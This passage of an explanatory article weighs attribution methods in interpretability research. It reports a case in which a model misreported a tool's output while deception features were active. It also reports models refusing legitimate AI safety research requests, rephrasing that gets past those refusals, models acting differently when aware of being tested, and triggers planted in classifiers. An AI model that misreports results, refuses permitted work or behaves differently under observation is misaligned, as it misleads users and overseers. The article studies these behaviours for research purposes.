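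Anthropic also published evidence that complicates its conclusion. After the model wrote 491, features for deception and false information became active. A second model, trained to describe internal activations in words, produced the description "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Anthropic inferred that the first model recognized the discrepancy after writing the number. A further behavioral test could instruct the model to copy the tool's output exactly and flag any disagreement separately. If it still misreported the result, a mix-up between two sources would be a less convincing explanation.

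Anthropic also studied why its models refuse legitimate requests to help with AI safety research. The refusal rate was about 60% for the Claude 4.5 models and 14% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blames wording that is common in attempted misuse, such as a user justifying a request in advance, and notes that rephrasing often avoids the refusals. Active features suggested that the model classified the requests as harmful. The rephrasing results are better evidence because they show what happens when the input changes. Removing only the justifications and counting the refusals again would show how much the justifications contribute.

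Anthropic did intervene on internal features when it studied how awareness of being tested affects the model's behavior. It inhibited the internal representations of that awareness and repeated its behavioral audits. This measures the effect on behavior directly, which an attribution graph without an intervention doesn't.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), from OpenAI, uses attribution to find internal features behind misaligned answers. The team's earlier work compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning. It first selected the features whose activity had changed most, then tested these candidates by steering the model with them and sampling its answers. If steering with a candidate doesn't change the behavior, researchers can discard it, so a misleading score in the first step wastes time but doesn't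 lead to a false conclusion.

### How useful attributions are in practice

Defenders of attribution mostly value it for suggesting what to test. In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used token attributions to help people find inputs that fooled a language classifier. The attributions highlighted words worth changing, and people could check each change immediately by running the classifier on the altered text. The approach worked, but it took a lot of human effort, and the researchers thought it would be hard to scale.

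Skeptics reply that each attribution covers only one input, and that researchers could learn the same things by looking at how a model handles varied examples. In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on image classifiers with a planted trigger, a small pattern that controls the classifier's answer. They measured the average difference between each attribution map and a map of the trigger. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map.

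A blank map is hard to beat on average error when the trigger is small. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.05. A map that scores every trigger pixel 1 and every other pixel 0.1 has an average error of 0.095, even though it ranks every trigger pixel above the rest. The result therefore doesn't show that the maps were useless to a person looking for the trigger.

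Other critics have similar doubts about newer methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a model's activations. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on sparse autoencoders, cites the complaint that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis and attribution, which serve here as baselines.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, agree that attribution often measures local sensitivity rather than the effect of a meaningful intervention. They propose changing how the model is trained. They train their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked tokens in texts where anywhere from none to all of the tokens are masked. Because the model has been trained on masked inputs, a change in its output when a passage is masked is less likely to be caused by the input being unusual.

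The strongest practical argument for attribution is that it can save work on long prompts. If one of 200 paragraphs triggered a harmful answer, withholding each in turn to find it takes 200 runs. Using Integrated Gradients with 50 steps and then testing the five highest-scoring paragraphs takes 50 gradient calculations and five runs. This shortcut can miss a cause with a low share of the attribution, such as the name in the loan application. A fair comparison would give two teams the same computing budget and the same misbehaving models, let only one team use attributions, and count how many causes each team confirms by intervention.
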